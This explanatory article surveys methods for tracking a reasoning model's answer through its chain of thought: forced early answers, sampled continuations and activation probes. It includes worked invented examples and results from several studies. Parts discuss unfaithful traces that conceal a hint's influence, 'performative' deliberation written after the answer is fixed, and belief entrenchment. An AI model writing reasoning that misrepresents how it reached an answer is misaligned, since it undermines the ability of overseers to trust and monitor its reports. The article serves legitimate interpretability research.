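# Tracking a language model's answer through its reasoning trace: forced answers, information gain and probes

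## What does it mean to track an answer through a reasoning trace?

A reasoning model is a language model that writes out its working, called the reasoning trace or chain of thought, before it gives a final answer. Tracking an answer through the trace means stopping at many points, finding out which answer the model favours at each, and following how that changes up to the end. Traces have grown much longer since 2023. In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Lanham, Chen and colleagues, 2023), a chat model asked to think step by step wrote about four sentences. In *Thought Anchors* (Bogdan, Macar and colleagues, 2025), a 14-billion-parameter reasoning model was given ten hard maths problems, and its responses averaged 144 sentences, or roughly 4,200 tokens.

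Researchers have two reasons to track a model's answer through its trace. The first is that developers and safety researchers would like to read the trace as a record of how the model reached its decision, and *Position* (2026), a paper on self-consistency in language models, warns that nothing guarantees the record is accurate. The second is the cost of the tokens a model generates after its answer has settled. In *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later*, Datta, Zhao and colleagues (2026) made the small model Qwen3-4B answer after every sentence of its traces. The answer changed at some point in only 32% of queries, and the model wrote another 760 tokens on average after the last change. In *On the Interplay between Backtracking and Latent Confidence Directions in Reasoning Models*, Cheng, Sodagar and colleagues (2026) counted the answers that three 32-billion-parameter models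 proposed in their traces. Between 84% and 89% of traces contained only one answer, but the model proposed it about five to nine times before stopping. Some of that repetition may be useful, since it is hard to tell afterwards whether a check that found no error could have found one.

### From next tokens to answers

A language model produces text one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one. It takes in the question and everything it has written so far, and computes a score for every token in its vocabulary. A function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities that add up to one. The software then draws a token according to those probabilities, appends it to the text and runs the model again. The trace is therefore input as well as output. Gonzàlez I Català, Bibiane-Schönlieb and colleagues (2026), in *Answer-Distribution Trajectories*, write the probability of a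 whole trace C, made of K tokens, given a question Q, as a product with one factor for each draw:

p(C | Q) = p(C₁ | Q) × p(C₂ | Q, C₁) × … × p(C_K | Q, C₁, …, C_K₋₁)

Because the model samples each token randomly, the same question can lead to different traces and final answers. The model writes a marker to close the trace, then writes the answer in the same way, with the finished trace as part of its input.

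The model produces its answer in a single pass after the trace ends, and a single pass is too shallow to carry out a long series of dependent steps. *Ceiling of a Task* (2026), a theoretical paper, concludes from this that the multi-step work has to be complete by the end of the trace, so that a simple computation could get the answer from the question and the trace together. How much earlier the answer is available varies and has to be determined empirically.

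Researchers divide the trace into steps. Bogdan's and Datta's teams each treat a sentence as a step, while *Reasoning Theater* (Boppana, Ma and colleagues, 2026), a study from the AI company Goodfire and Harvard University, uses paragraphs. A prefix is the question plus the trace up to a chosen step, so the prefix at step 0 is the question alone.

Next-token probabilities are not yet probabilities over answers, but for a multiple-choice question the conversion is short. At the place where the answer letter belongs, Boppana and colleagues take the model's raw scores for the four letters, ignore every other token, and apply softmax to those four alone. With z for a raw score, the probability of option A is

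P(A) = exp(z_A) / [exp(z_A) + exp(z_B) + exp(z_C) + exp(z_D)]

This is equivalent to dividing each letter's next-token probability by the sum of the four. Suppose the model gives the tokens A, B, C and D probabilities of .20, .15, .10 and .05, with the remaining half spread over other tokens. The answer probabilities are then .40, .30, .20 and .10. These don't show how much probability the four letters had in total. If the letters had shared only .01 in the same proportions, the answer probabilities would be the same, even though the model would have been very unlikely to produce a letter next.

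A maths problem has no list of options to score, so researchers let the model write out its answer, then compare or count the results. Bogdan and colleagues did this 100 times at every sentence of the trace.

The model outputs scores and text. Inside it, each layer computes a list of numbers for every token, and these lists are called activations. *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision* (Han, Kim and Jeon, 2026) uses models including Qwen3.5-4B, a small model with 32 layers whose activations are lists of 2,560 numbers. Each activation depends only on its own token and the tokens before it, so the trace, which comes after the question, cannot change the question's activations.

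If a researcher can read the answer from the model's activations on the question, the model worked it out before writing any reasoning. *MicroLens* (2026) describes a viewer for this kind of check. The viewer uses "lenses", which translate an activation into a ranking of words. In one case, "Canberra" ranked first at the question mark from layer 25 of 34 onwards, long before the model wrote "Australia" in its trace.

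### Three ways of reading the answer midway

Forced answering keeps only a prefix of the trace, closes it, and makes the model answer immediately. This gives the answer the model would give if it had to stop there or, with the conversion above, a probability for each option, called the forced-answer distribution. Lanham and colleagues used the method in 2023 under the name early answering. Repeating it after every step gives an answer trajectory, which Datta and colleagues write as A₀, A₁, …, Aₙ, where A₀ is the answer without reasoning and Aₙ is the answer after the full trace.

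Sampling continuations means letting the model finish its reasoning many times from the same prefix and counting how often each final answer comes up. The shares make up the continuation distribution. Gonzàlez I Català and colleagues write the probability of an answer at step k as a sum over every possible continuation of the trace, each weighted by how likely the model is to produce it. There are too many continuations to list, so researchers sample them. *It's the Problem, Not the Path* (2026) calls this the standard counterfactual tool for interpreting traces and describes it as estimating where a prefix leads. The method takes a lot of compute. At 100 continuations per sentence, the number Bogdan and colleagues used, a trace of 144 sentences would need more than 14,000 further runs.

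The two distributions can differ at the same prefix. For example, a model may be one calculation short of the answer and almost certain to do that calculation next. It would then guess if forced to answer immediately, but reach the same answer nearly every time if allowed to continue reasoning.

A probe is a small classifier that researchers train on a model's activations, here usually to predict the final answer. It can be applied at any token with very little computation and without making the model write anything. However, it detects information without showing what the model does with it. Just before a model writes the name of a candidate answer, for example, its activations have to encode that name, whether or not the model ends up choosing that candidate. Han and colleagues therefore argue that being able to read an answer with a probe does not by itself show that the model has settled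 on it.

These methods usually target the model's final answer, whether or not it matches the correct answer in the benchmark's key. In *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026) look for the step at which the model's answer settles on the one it gives after the full trace. They deliberately leave out correctness, since a model can settle early and firmly on a mistake. Other questions do require the key. For example, Gonzàlez I Català and colleagues use it to identify "escapes", traces in which the correct answer leads at the start but not at the end.

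In this literature, "accuracy" can mean agreement with the model's final answer or with the correct answer. Boppana and colleagues score their probes against the final answer for most of their study, but against the correct answer when they test whether a model could stop early. Han and colleagues kept only traces that ended correctly in their main experiments, so the final answer and the correct answer are the same there.

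### An invented example

The numbers below are invented. A model answers a question with four options, A to D, and its trace has six steps and ends with the answer B. Each row gives the forced-answer distribution after one step.

| Step | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (no reasoning) | .40 | .30 | .20 | .10 |
| 1 | .55 | .25 | .12 | .08 |
| 2 | .35 | .50 | .10 | .05 |
| 3 | .60 | .30 | .06 | .04 |
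| 4 | .08 | .88 | .02 | .02 |
| 5 | .04 | .93 | .02 | .01 |
| 6 | .03 | .95 | .01 | .01 |

Given only the question, the model assigns the highest probability to A, with B close behind. The first step raises A's probability. After the second step, B leads with only half of the total probability, but the third step puts A back in front, at its highest probability so far. At step 4, A's probability collapses and B's rises to nearly 100%. The last two steps raise B's slightly further. C and D decline from the start and never lead.

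Someone who saw only the final answer would know none of this. Gonzàlez I Català and colleagues illustrate their method with a similar example, in which the leading answer changes from 12 to 18.

The table doesn't show whether B is correct or which answer the trace was likely to reach from step 3. The .60 for A at that step means that the model would probably have said A if cut off there. It doesn't measure how often continuations from step 3 would end in A, since step 4 may have happened by chance or been almost certain to follow.

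### Fixed, visible in the text, and true

Steps 5 and 6 seem to have made no difference to the answer. Lanham and colleagues define post-hoc reasoning as reasoning "produced after a certain conclusion has already been guaranteed". They point out that a trace does not cause the answer merely because it comes first.

It is tempting to go straight from "post-hoc" to "misleading". That runs together three questions:

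- Is the answer already fixed, so that further reasoning will not change it?
- Can a reader tell this from the text?
- Is the text a true account of the computation that produced the answer?

Forced answers, continuations and probes all provide evidence about whether the answer is fixed. Whether a reader can tell depends on the text of the trace, and researchers often test this with a text monitor, a second language model that reads the trace so far and reports which answer, if any, it points to. *MamaReason* (2026), a study of clinical language models, separates these two questions by comparing the answer a model produces from a prefix with the diagnosis already explicit in the saved text. The last question is whether the trace is faithful. Lanham and colleagues use Jacovi and Goldberg's earlier definition, under which a faithful explanation "accurately represents the reasoning process behind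 the model's prediction".

A probe can detect a model's answer while the written reasoning still appears undecided. Boppana and colleagues asked DeepSeek-R1, a large open-weight reasoning model, a multiple-choice question about the meaning of the term "New World Order". Their probe gave option B more than 90% from the start of the trace. The model wrote that it needed to recall the term, then went through all four options three times while the probe's reading stayed the same. They call this performative reasoning, meaning text that reads as deliberation although the answer can already be decoded with high confidence. Goodfire's *Reasoning Theater* post, a plain-language account of the study, adds that "performative" is not meant to imply that the model is being deceptive.

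Reasoning can be post-hoc and still faithful. A model might state its answer in the first sentence and then actually check it in the rest of the trace. A trace can also be unfaithful when the answer forms late. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) gives the example of a misleading hint in the prompt that changes the model's answer without the trace revealing the hint's influence. Lanham and colleagues say explicitly that neither property determines the other, though they think reasoning that is not post-hoc has fewer ways of being unfaithful. *FaithCoT-Bench* (2025), a benchmark for judging individual traces, separates faithfulness from correctness, and a trace that accurately reports a flawed line of reasoning can count as faithful.

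Suppose that steps 5 and 6 of the invented example recheck the arithmetic of step 4. The forced answers show that B was well ahead before the recheck began, but not whether the sentences describe a check that took place inside the model or only resemble one. Reading the trace more closely would not help much. *How Does Unfaithful Reasoning Emerge from Autoregressive Training?* (2026) makes this point with small synthetic problems. Even when every line of a chain is consistent with the line before, the chain alone does not distinguish step-by-step reasoning from an explanation written afterward. A researcher has to change a step and see whether the answer changes with it to tell the two apart.

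## How does forcing an early answer work?

The simplest way to change a trace is to end it early. Suppose a model answers B after its full trace, but A when a researcher stops the trace halfway. Then the second half affected the answer. If the model answers B either way, it could have reached B without the second half.

### The procedure

Scalena and colleagues spell out the method in full:

1. Let the model answer the question normally, and save the trace.
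2. Split the trace into n steps. They split it into sentences, at the closing punctuation.
3. Keep the question and the first i steps, and delete the rest.
4. Add the marker that this model uses to close its trace. Without it, a reasoning model would carry on reasoning.
5. Add an answer suffix, which is the beginning of an answer for the model to complete. For maths and multiple-choice questions they use "Therefore, the final answer is `\boxed{`".
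6. Let the model continue, and record the answer it writes or the probabilities it gives to the next token.
7. Repeat this for every i from 0 to n.

The input at step i is therefore

Xᵢ = P + [start of trace] + Cᵢ + [end of trace] + S

where P is the prompt with the question, Cᵢ is the first i sentences of the trace, S is the suffix, and the plus signs join pieces of text. X₀ contains an empty trace and Xₙ the whole one. The answer after the full trace comes from the same suffix as all the others, so a difference between two answers in the trajectory can't be due to the way the researcher asked.

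*Parallel-Probe* (2026) describes a variant that inserts the closing marker at regular intervals. Its example question asks how many random numbers between 0 and 1 it takes, on average, for their sum to exceed 1. One trace begins by noting that each number adds about 0.5 on average. If the trace is cut off there, the model answers 2. The correct answer is the constant e, about 2.72. Across four traces, the consensus is 2 at the first cut and e at the next three.

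A trace with n steps needs n + 1 forced answers, but each one can take little compute. While a model writes, the software stores its intermediate results for the text so far in the key-value cache. In *Chain-of-Probe*, Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) add the suffix after a step, read the next-token probabilities, delete the suffix's entries from the cache and let the model continue. For k steps and a suffix of l tokens, the extra work is k × l tokens. With a ten-token suffix, a trace of 144 sentences and 4,200 tokens (the average that Bogdan and colleagues reported) would need 1,440 extra tokens, about a third of its own length. Having the model write out whole answers takes more compute.

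### Choices that change the result

Shorter steps locate a change more precisely but require more runs. Scalena's team point out that a model may settle on an answer mid-sentence, in which case their sentence-by-sentence method places the change slightly too late. Boppana and colleagues cut only at blank lines between paragraphs, so they would miss an answer that changes and changes back within a paragraph.

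The suffix varies a lot between studies. Wang's team use "So, the answer is (", while Lanham and colleagues add a new question that asks for the single most likely answer. An open bracket or brace leaves the model little to write except an answer, so it has no natural way to indicate that it is undecided. Scalena and colleagues call the suffix a soft intervention for this reason. Whether the forced answer counts as the model's belief is a separate question. Boppana and colleagues note that the suffix also gives the model a few more passes between the cut and the answer, in which it can combine information from the text so far. A forced answer can therefore reflect slightly more than the model had worked out at the cut.

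For multiple-choice questions, Boppana's team applies softmax to the option letters alone, which hides how much probability the letters have in total. Wang and colleagues keep that information by applying softmax to the whole vocabulary and then picking out the letters' probabilities. In the earlier example, A had a next-token probability of .20. If the probabilities of all four letters double at the next step, Wang's method shows confidence in A rising from .20 to .40, while Boppana's gives .40 at both steps.

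Free-form answers need an equivalence test, since a model may write 3/2 at one step and 1.5 at the next. Scalena and colleagues let the model write up to 64 tokens, strip spacing and formatting, and count two answers as equal if the remaining text is identical. If it isn't, a program parses both as mathematical expressions and checks whether they are equal. If the program can't find an answer in the text, they record that the model made no guess. Other kinds of answer need looser tests. Datta and colleagues also studied models that write search queries. They use a separate model to convert each query to a vector, and treat two queries as the same answer if their vectors point in nearly the same direction (a cosine similarity of at least 0.9). The choice of threshold affects how often the answer appears to change.

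Researchers can either take the most likely token, which is called greedy decoding, or sample from the probabilities. At step 2 of the invented example in the previous section, B had a probability of .50 and A had .35. Greedy decoding would record B every time, while sampling would record A in about a third of runs. Greedy answers are reproducible, but they don't show changes in probability that leave the leading answer the same, such as B's rise from .88 to .95 over the last steps.

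Greedy decoding doesn't make trajectories smooth, though. For multiple-choice questions, Datta's team record the option with the highest probability, so the recorded answer doesn't depend on random sampling. They still found about three "transient flips" per trace, in which the answer changes for at most three steps and then changes back. They regard most of these as local instability and filter them out with a rule called hold-for-k, which counts a new answer only once it has lasted k steps in a row. In the invented example, the leading answers at steps 0 to 6 are A, A, B, A, B, B, B. With k = 2, the filtered trajectory changes from A to B only at step 5. The filter removes the brief change to B at step 2, but it also records the lasting change, which begins at step 4, one step late.

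Studies also differ in which traces they keep. Scalena and colleagues drop every trace where the model already answers correctly without reasoning, and every trace where reasoning raises its confidence in the correct answer by less than 0.5. This removes many of the questions where the model is most likely to have had its answer from the start. Their results describe cases where reasoning helped, so they aren't directly comparable with averages over a whole benchmark.

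### When two answers start with the same token

Researchers often take the probability of an answer's first token as the model's confidence in the whole answer. This works for option letters, which are one token long, but it can fail for longer answers because two different answers may begin with the same token. Scalena and colleagues call this a first-token collision.

Their example is Qwen3-14B's answer to a question from AIME 2025, a set of competition maths problems. After the full trace the model answered 49, which it writes as two tokens, 4 and 9. At an earlier prefix the candidates included 420, 406, 40 and 44 as well as 49. All of them begin with 4, so a high probability for 4 would look like confidence in 49 even if the model were about to write 420. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the model gives 4 a probability of .90 and then, once it has written the 4, gives 9 a probability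 of .10. The probability that its answer starts with 49 is .90 × .10 = .09, a tenth of the probability of the first token alone.

Collisions affected about 9% of traces on average, but the rate depended heavily on the benchmark:

| Benchmark | gpt-oss-20b | gemma-4-26B | Qwen3-14B |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 (competition maths) | 10.9% | 11.9% | 11.7% |
| AIME 2025 (harder competition maths) | 0.8% | 56.7% | 12.1% |
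| ZebraLogic (logic puzzles) | 3.0% | 0.0% | 4.0% |
| GPQA-Diamond (multiple-choice science) | 0.3% | 0.0% | 1.2% |

The 56.7% for Google's gemma-4-26B is 51 of 90 traces. Scalena's team attribute this figure to how the model writes. The model may give its final answer as a sum such as 21 + 56 − 7 = 70, which begins with the same token as an intermediate guess of 21.

They discard every trace in which a collision occurs. This protects the confidence measure but biases the sample towards problems whose candidate answers differ in their first token. Wang and colleagues avoid collisions by restricting their method to single-token answers. Datta and colleagues' method is more vulnerable to collisions. For maths problems, they record only the most likely token at each step, because most answers in their dataset are short numbers that they expect to fit into one token. But they also use Qwen3 models,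 and if these split numbers as Qwen3-14B does, the method would miss a change from 420 to 49.

### The first experiment, in 2023

Lanham and colleagues introduced the method to find out whether models use the reasoning they write. They sampled 100 traces per question from a 175-billion-parameter chat model on eight multiple-choice benchmarks. Most traces (89%) were three to six sentences long. The team forced an answer before the first sentence and after each later one, and checked whether it matched the answer the model gave after the complete trace.

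The area over the curve summarises the results for each benchmark in one number. The curve plots how often the answer from a shortened trace matches the answer from the full trace, against how much of the trace the model kept. The area over the curve is the space between it and a flat line at 100%. A value of 0 means that cutting the trace never changed the answer, and larger values mean that the model needed more of its reasoning to reach its answer.

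Suppose, with invented figures, that every trace has four sentences. The forced answer matches in 40% of traces with no reasoning, 50% after one sentence, 60% after two, 90% after three and 100% after four. Each sentence takes up a quarter of the horizontal axis. With straight lines between the points, the area under the curve is

0.25 × (0.45 + 0.55 + 0.75 + 0.95) = 0.675

where each number in the brackets is the average of two neighbouring points. The area over the curve is 1 − 0.675 = 0.325. When traces differ in length, Lanham's team calculate the area separately for each length and take an average weighted by how common each length is. If 60% of traces had four sentences and an area of 0.325, and the other 40% had five sentences and an area of 0.20, the benchmark would score 0.6 × 0.325 + 0.4 × 0.20 = 0.275.

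The eight benchmarks came out very differently:

| Benchmark | Type of question | Area over the curve | Accuracy without and with reasoning | Gain (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AQuA | algebra word problems | 0.44 | 28%, 43% | +15.3 |
| LogiQA | logic questions from a civil service exam | 0.26 | 42%, 43% | +1.0 |
| MMLU | exam questions in 57 subjects | 0.12 | 68%, 71% | +3.8 |
| HellaSwag | choosing how a text continues | 0.12 | 71%, 66% | −4.7 |
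| TruthfulQA | common misconceptions | 0.11 | 59%, 63% | +4.4 |
| OpenBookQA | elementary science | 0.07 | 82%, 84% | +2.7 |
| ARC Challenge | harder school science | 0.05 | 88%, 90% | +2.3 |
| ARC Easy | easier school science | 0.02 | 96%, 96% | +0.8 |

On AQuA, reasoning changed the answer more than 60% of the time. On the three benchmarks at the bottom, it did so less than 10% of the time. A low rate was nearly unavoidable on ARC Easy, because the model was right 96% of the time both with and without reasoning. Whenever the two answers differed, at least one was wrong, so they could differ in at most about 8% of cases.

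Lanham's team were surprised that the area over the curve had little to do with how much reasoning improved accuracy. LogiQA had the second-largest area but almost no gain, and on HellaSwag reasoning lowered accuracy. Across all eight benchmarks the correlation between the area and the gain is about 0.7, but nearly all of that comes from AQuA, and without it the correlation is about −0.1. This may be because the area counts every change of answer, including changes from right to wrong. A model that changes as many answers from right to wrong as from wrong to right depends on its reasoning but gains no accuracy from it.

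A single area also doesn't show when the answers change. If every trace switched to its final answer 30% of the way through, the area would be 0.3. It would also be about 0.3 if 70% of traces never changed their answer and the other 30% changed it at the very end.

The team then compared how often models of different sizes gave a different answer with their full reasoning than with none. On seven of the eight benchmarks, a 13-billion-parameter model changed its answer more often than the 175-billion-parameter one. On six, it changed its answer more often than any other size, including smaller models, which gained little or no accuracy from reasoning. On addition problems, whose difficulty the team could control, answers also changed less often in larger models and on easier sums. This is probably because a more capable model can more often get the answer without writing anything down. Lanham's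 team concluded that whether reasoning is post-hoc depends on the model as well as the task. Boppana and colleagues found a broadly similar pattern in 2026 with probes on models from the DeepSeek-R1 family, although their 7-, 14- and 32-billion-parameter models hardly differed from one another.

Current traces are much longer. Among the gpt-oss-20b traces that Scalena and colleagues studied, the median length ranged from 252 tokens, for MATH-500 traces that never passed through another answer, to 5,910 tokens, for ZebraLogic traces that passed through more than three. Lanham's team could locate a change of answer only crudely, because each cut to a four-sentence trace removes a quarter of the reasoning. Few of those cuts were informative, since the 2023 model almost always stated its answer in the last sentence or two. In a trace of 144 sentences, each sentence is less than 1% of the total,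 so researchers can now look for the particular one at which the answer changed. But long traces also leave far more room for brief flips, so smoothing and the choice of step matter more than they did in 2023.

### Chain-of-Probe

Lanham's team mainly asked whether the answer had changed, while Wang and colleagues recorded the model's confidence in every option after every sentence and looked for patterns in how it rose and fell. Their method, Chain-of-Probe, is forced answering with a short suffix and, despite its name, doesn't use a classifier trained on activations. The seven models they tested were open-weight chat models from 2023 and 2024 with 7 to 70 billion parameters, so the findings describe models that newer ones have since surpassed.

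They say a model "answers early" if the same option has the highest probability at every point where the reasoning is cut off, including before it begins. In the four models they measured this for, it happened in 43% to 52% of cases on MMLU and 12% to 26% on BBH, a collection of harder reasoning tasks. Datta's team later used newer Qwen3 models and much longer traces, and found no lasting change of answer in about half of their multiple-choice questions.

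Accuracy was higher when the answer never changed. The largest model, LLaMA-2-70B, got 86% of those MMLU questions right, compared with 39% of the questions on which it changed its answer. Wang's team argue that this gap reflects the difficulty of the questions rather than harm from reasoning, because models tend to have the right answer to easy questions from the start and to change their answers on hard ones, where they are less accurate anyway. As evidence, they found that reasoning generally corrected more answers than it spoiled. The smallest LLaMA-2 model also answered early less often in science and maths subjects (35%) than across MMLU as a whole (51%).

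They next tested whether confidence could pick out the best of several traces. Their score is the average probability of the final answer across all cuts, plus its average change per step:

score = (p₀ + p₁ + … + p_k) / (k + 1) + (p_k − p₀) / k

For answer B in the invented example, the probabilities are .30, .25, .50, .30, .88, .93 and .95. Their average is .587, the average change is (.95 − .30) / 6 = .108, and the score is about .70. Wang's team sampled five traces per question and used the answer from the highest-scoring trace. This gave an average accuracy of 63.3% on MMLU across the seven models, compared with 62.8% for a majority vote among the five answers. The majority vote did better on some combinations of model and benchmark.

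A correct answer doesn't guarantee correct reasoning. Wang's team had GPT-4 check traces from ARC Challenge and counted a trace as flawed if it contained any error. Depending on the model, 17% to 27% of correct answers came with flawed reasoning. The team also compared GPT-4's verdicts with those of four PhD students and found a correlation of 0.88, which is good, but the comparison covered only 50 samples.

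In some of these cases, the error coincided with a drop in confidence. One question asked which bodies a model of the moon's phases should include. The language model wrongly wrote in its trace that the phases come mainly from the gravitational relationship between the Earth and the moon, which fits option A, "the moon and Earth". The probability of the correct answer, C (the moon, the sun and Earth), fell sharply after that statement, but the language model still chose C.

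Wang's team used such drops to detect flawed traces. They trained a decision tree, a simple classifier made of yes-or-no rules, on 200 traces from one model. The tree used three numbers from each trajectory: the highest confidence, the lowest, and the largest drop from one step to the next. If the tree rejected a trace, the model tried again. This raised the share of traces with no errors from 62% under greedy decoding to 75.5%, with an average of about four attempts per question. When the tree accepted a trace, it was right 88% of the time, but it also rejected about 30% of the sound traces.

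The tree's mistakes suggest a limit on what an answer trajectory can reveal. The tree accepted 109 flawed traces from LLaMA-2-7B. In about 90% of them, the model favoured the same answer from start to finish, generally with high confidence, so there was often no drop to detect.

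## Is a forced answer what the model would have concluded anyway?

A forced answer can differ from the one the model would have reached on its own, even when the measurement is done correctly, because the model's own answer also depends on reasoning it hasn't written yet.

### Two distributions at one prefix

Let Q be the question, Cₖ the first k steps of the trace, and Y the answer. The forced-answer distribution gives each answer a the probability

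fₖ(a) = p(Y = a | Q, Cₖ, stop now)

where "stop now" stands for the closing marker and the answer suffix. The continuation distribution gives it

pₖ(a) = Σ p(c | Q, Cₖ) × p(Y = a | Q, Cₖ, c)

where the sum runs over every text c that could complete the trace. One possible completion is no text at all, which happens if the model closes its trace immediately. Apart from the suffix, forced answering puts all the weight on that one completion, although a model in the middle of a calculation would hardly ever choose it. Once the trace is finished, there is nothing left to write and the two distributions coincide, again apart from the suffix.

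Suppose a model has to work out 17 × 24 + 19 × 13, which is 655. The probabilities in this table are invented:

| Step | Text written | Forced answer is 655 | Continuations end in 655 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (none) | .05 | .97 |
| 1 | 17 × 24 = 408 | .10 | .98 |
| 2 | 19 × 13 = 247 | .90 | .99 |
| 3 | 408 + 247 = 655 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

If the model has to answer after step 1, it must multiply 19 by 13 and add 408 within a few passes. It may well get the sum wrong, or just repeat 408. If it can go on writing, the remaining work is easy and nearly every continuation reaches 655. The second product therefore looks like the decisive step when we force answers, but the continuations suggest that no step made much difference, since the outcome was almost certain before the trace began.

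If the model had mistakenly written 17 × 24 = 418, the share of continuations reaching 655 would drop to the rate at which the model catches such errors. The forced answer at that step was already poor, so it would barely change.

### Confident answers that don't last

A model can also give a forced answer with high confidence that would change if the reasoning continued. Bogdan and colleagues examined a trace in which the model works out how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. The model first multiplies the five base-16 digits by four binary digits each to get 20. The correct answer is 19, because the leading 6 is 110 in binary, which has only three digits. If cut off right after the multiplication, the model would probably answer 20 with high confidence. But the model solved each problem in this study in 25% to 75% of attempts, so many continuations from that point may still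 end in 19.

In gpt-oss-20b's traces on MATH-500, Scalena and colleagues measured the answers that the model favoured for a while and then dropped. These answers had an average probability of .69. Each comes from a single trace, which shows that the model abandoned the answer but not how often it would do so.

Zhou, Rong and Lin (2026), in *Conserved Verdicts, Drifting Commitments*, measured both quantities at the same prefixes. They chose 90 points in the MATH-500 traces of a 1.5-billion-parameter model from the DeepSeek-R1 family, all at places where the forced answer was correct. At each point they inserted a sentence that began "Wait, I made an error earlier" and gave a wrong answer. They then forced an answer immediately, and separately let the model continue.

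| After the inserted sentence | Correct answer | Inserted wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Forced answer | 32.2% | 64.4% |
| Final answer of continuations | 93.6% | 5.0% |

Without the inserted sentence, 94.4% of continuations ended in the correct answer, so the sentence barely changed the model's final answer. But it greatly changed the forced answer, which seems mostly to have reflected the last number in the text. Because the researchers wrote the sentence themselves, this shows how far forced and final answers can diverge, but not how far they usually do.

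### Why continuation shares don't drift

Suppose 60% of continuations from the present prefix end in answer A. The next step takes the trace down one of two branches with equal chance. On the first branch, 90% of continuations end in A, and on the second, 30%. The expected share after the step is

0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.6

which is the present share. It has to be, because the continuations counted at the present prefix are the same ones that go down the two branches. With s for a possible next step, and leaving out Q for brevity, the general version is

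E[pₖ₊₁(a) | Cₖ] = Σ p(s | Cₖ) × p(Y = a | Cₖ, s) = p(Y = a | Cₖ) = pₖ(a)

The second equality is the law of total probability. The continuation distribution is a martingale, meaning that its expected next value equals its present value. This holds whether further reasoning helps or harms, as long as the model continues under the same settings throughout. Zhou and colleagues point out that a steady forecast of whether the trace will end correctly is therefore no evidence that further reasoning is harmless, since an accurate forecast already includes the effect of any harm.

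Forced answers don't have this property. Successive forced answers forecast different events, because fₖ describes a run that stops at step k and fₖ₊₁ describes a run that stops one step later. In the two-branch example, the forced probability of A could be .2 now and .9 or .3 after the next step. Its expected next value would be .6, a predictable rise of .4. In the arithmetic example, the forced probability of 655 was bound to rise once the model had written the second product.

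There is still a link between the two. When the trace ends, the forced answer is the final answer, so the expected forced probability of a at the end is simply pₖ(a). Subtracting the present forced probability gives

pₖ(a) − fₖ(a) = the expected change in the forced probability of a between step k and the end

At step 1 of the arithmetic example this is .98 − .10 = .88. Zhou and colleagues apply the identity to the correct answer, where the difference is the expected gain in accuracy from continuing. In their example, two traces each have a 50% chance of ending correctly, but the answer available now is right 75% of the time in the first and 25% in the second. Stopping now raises accuracy by 25 percentage points in the first trace and lowers it by 25 in the second, and the forecast of the final answer doesn't distinguish them.

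The martingale property also fails if a researcher sorts traces by how they ended. In the two-branch example, 45% of all traces take the first branch and end in A, and 15% take the second and end in A. Among the traces that end in A, the average share after the step is 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.3 = 0.75. Selection alone makes the curve for these traces rise from .60 to .75. Any study that follows the continuation share of each trace's own final answer will show some rise for the same reason.

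### How often the two agree in practice

Zhou's team also compared the two measures in unaltered traces. They forced an answer from the same model every 512 tokens and took the first point in each trace, up to token 2,048, where that answer was correct. They then ran four new continuations from each of the resulting 379 points. Any continuation that ended in a wrong answer counted as a loss, since the forced answer had been correct.

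Accuracy fell by 3.6 percentage points on average (95% confidence interval 2.2 to 5.2). All four continuations kept the correct answer at 348 of the 379 points, and the losses were concentrated in a few problems. At the 12 points where the original trace had ended in a wrong answer, 47.9% of new continuations kept the correct answer, compared with 98.0% at the other points.

When this model's forced answer was correct, it was nearly always the answer the model would have reached anyway. The test excludes wrong forced answers, which a reasoning model has more reason to revise, and it covers only one small model on maths problems.

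### Do stated beliefs drift?

No experiment could find drift in the true continuation distribution, because the martingale property follows from its definition. The confidence that a model expresses in its text comes with no such guarantee. He, Shirado and colleagues (2025), in *Martingale Score*, tested it on three kinds of question: forecasts of future events, contested opinions from the forum r/ChangeMyView, and whether a machine-learning conference accepted a paper. A judge model, GPT-4o, read the reasoning and rated the belief expressed at each step from 0 to 1. The team then fitted the line

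Δb = β₀ + β₁ × b + error

where b is the belief before a step and Δb is the change. The slope β₁ is the Martingale Score. It should be zero if the present belief doesn't predict the next change, and it is positive if claims that the model already favours tend to gain more support than claims it doubts.

The score was positive in 51 of the 54 combinations of model, prompt and type of question that used ordinary chain-of-thought reasoning. It averaged .037 for forecasts, .086 for conference papers and .103 for opinions. With a score of .1, a claim rated .8 gains .03 more per step than a claim rated .5, a small difference that can add up over a trace. Forecasts tended to be less accurate where the score was further from zero.

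He et al. interpret this as belief entrenchment, a tendency for the model to reason towards the view it already favoured. Models may instead hedge in their opening sentences and state the same view more plainly later. Sampling continuations could separate the two explanations, because if models were only hedging, the share of continuations reaching each answer would stay the same. Random errors by the judge are an unlikely cause. If the judge rates a claim too high by accident, its next rating will tend to be lower, which would push the score below zero.

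*From Drift to Coherence* (2026) tests repeated answers instead of reasoning steps. The model answered the same question repeatedly with its earlier answers in view. Its average answer drifted over the first few repetitions and then mostly stabilised.

### Following every answer at once

Gonzàlez I Català and colleagues estimated continuation distributions for sixteen open-weight models on GSM8K and SVAMP (school-level word problems), ARC (science questions) and the algebra part of MATH. They sampled one trace per question and ran 16 continuations from every sixteenth token. Most of the models are base or instruction-tuned and date from around 2024, and they capped generation at 600 tokens, so the traces are far shorter than those of current reasoning models.

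Earlier studies often reduced each distribution to its entropy, which is low when one answer dominates and high when several compete. This loses information. With two possible answers, for example, the distributions (.9, .1) and (.1, .9) have the same entropy, so a trace that stays at the first throughout has the same entropy curve as one that stays at the second, even though the leading answers are opposite. The team found the same problem in real traces. When they matched traces from different models on the same question by their entropy curves, even close matches could differ in which answer was leading and whether it was correct.

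They then classified traces by when the correct answer had the largest share of continuations:

| Trace's own answer | Type | When the correct answer leads |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | Stable success | Throughout |
| Correct | Rescue | Not at the start, but at the end |
| Correct | Detour success | At the start and end, but not throughout |
| Correct | Fragile success | Not at the end |
| Wrong | Never discovered | Never |
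| Wrong | Escape | At the start, but not at the end |
| Wrong | Failed rescue | Only somewhere in between |
| Wrong | Stochastic miss | At the end |

Fragile successes and stochastic misses can occur because the model samples its answer even after the full trace, so it sometimes gives one that isn't the most likely. Models with similar accuracy had very different mixtures of these types. Two models can therefore get the same number of questions wrong, one mostly because it reaches correct answers and then loses them, and the other mostly because it never reaches them.

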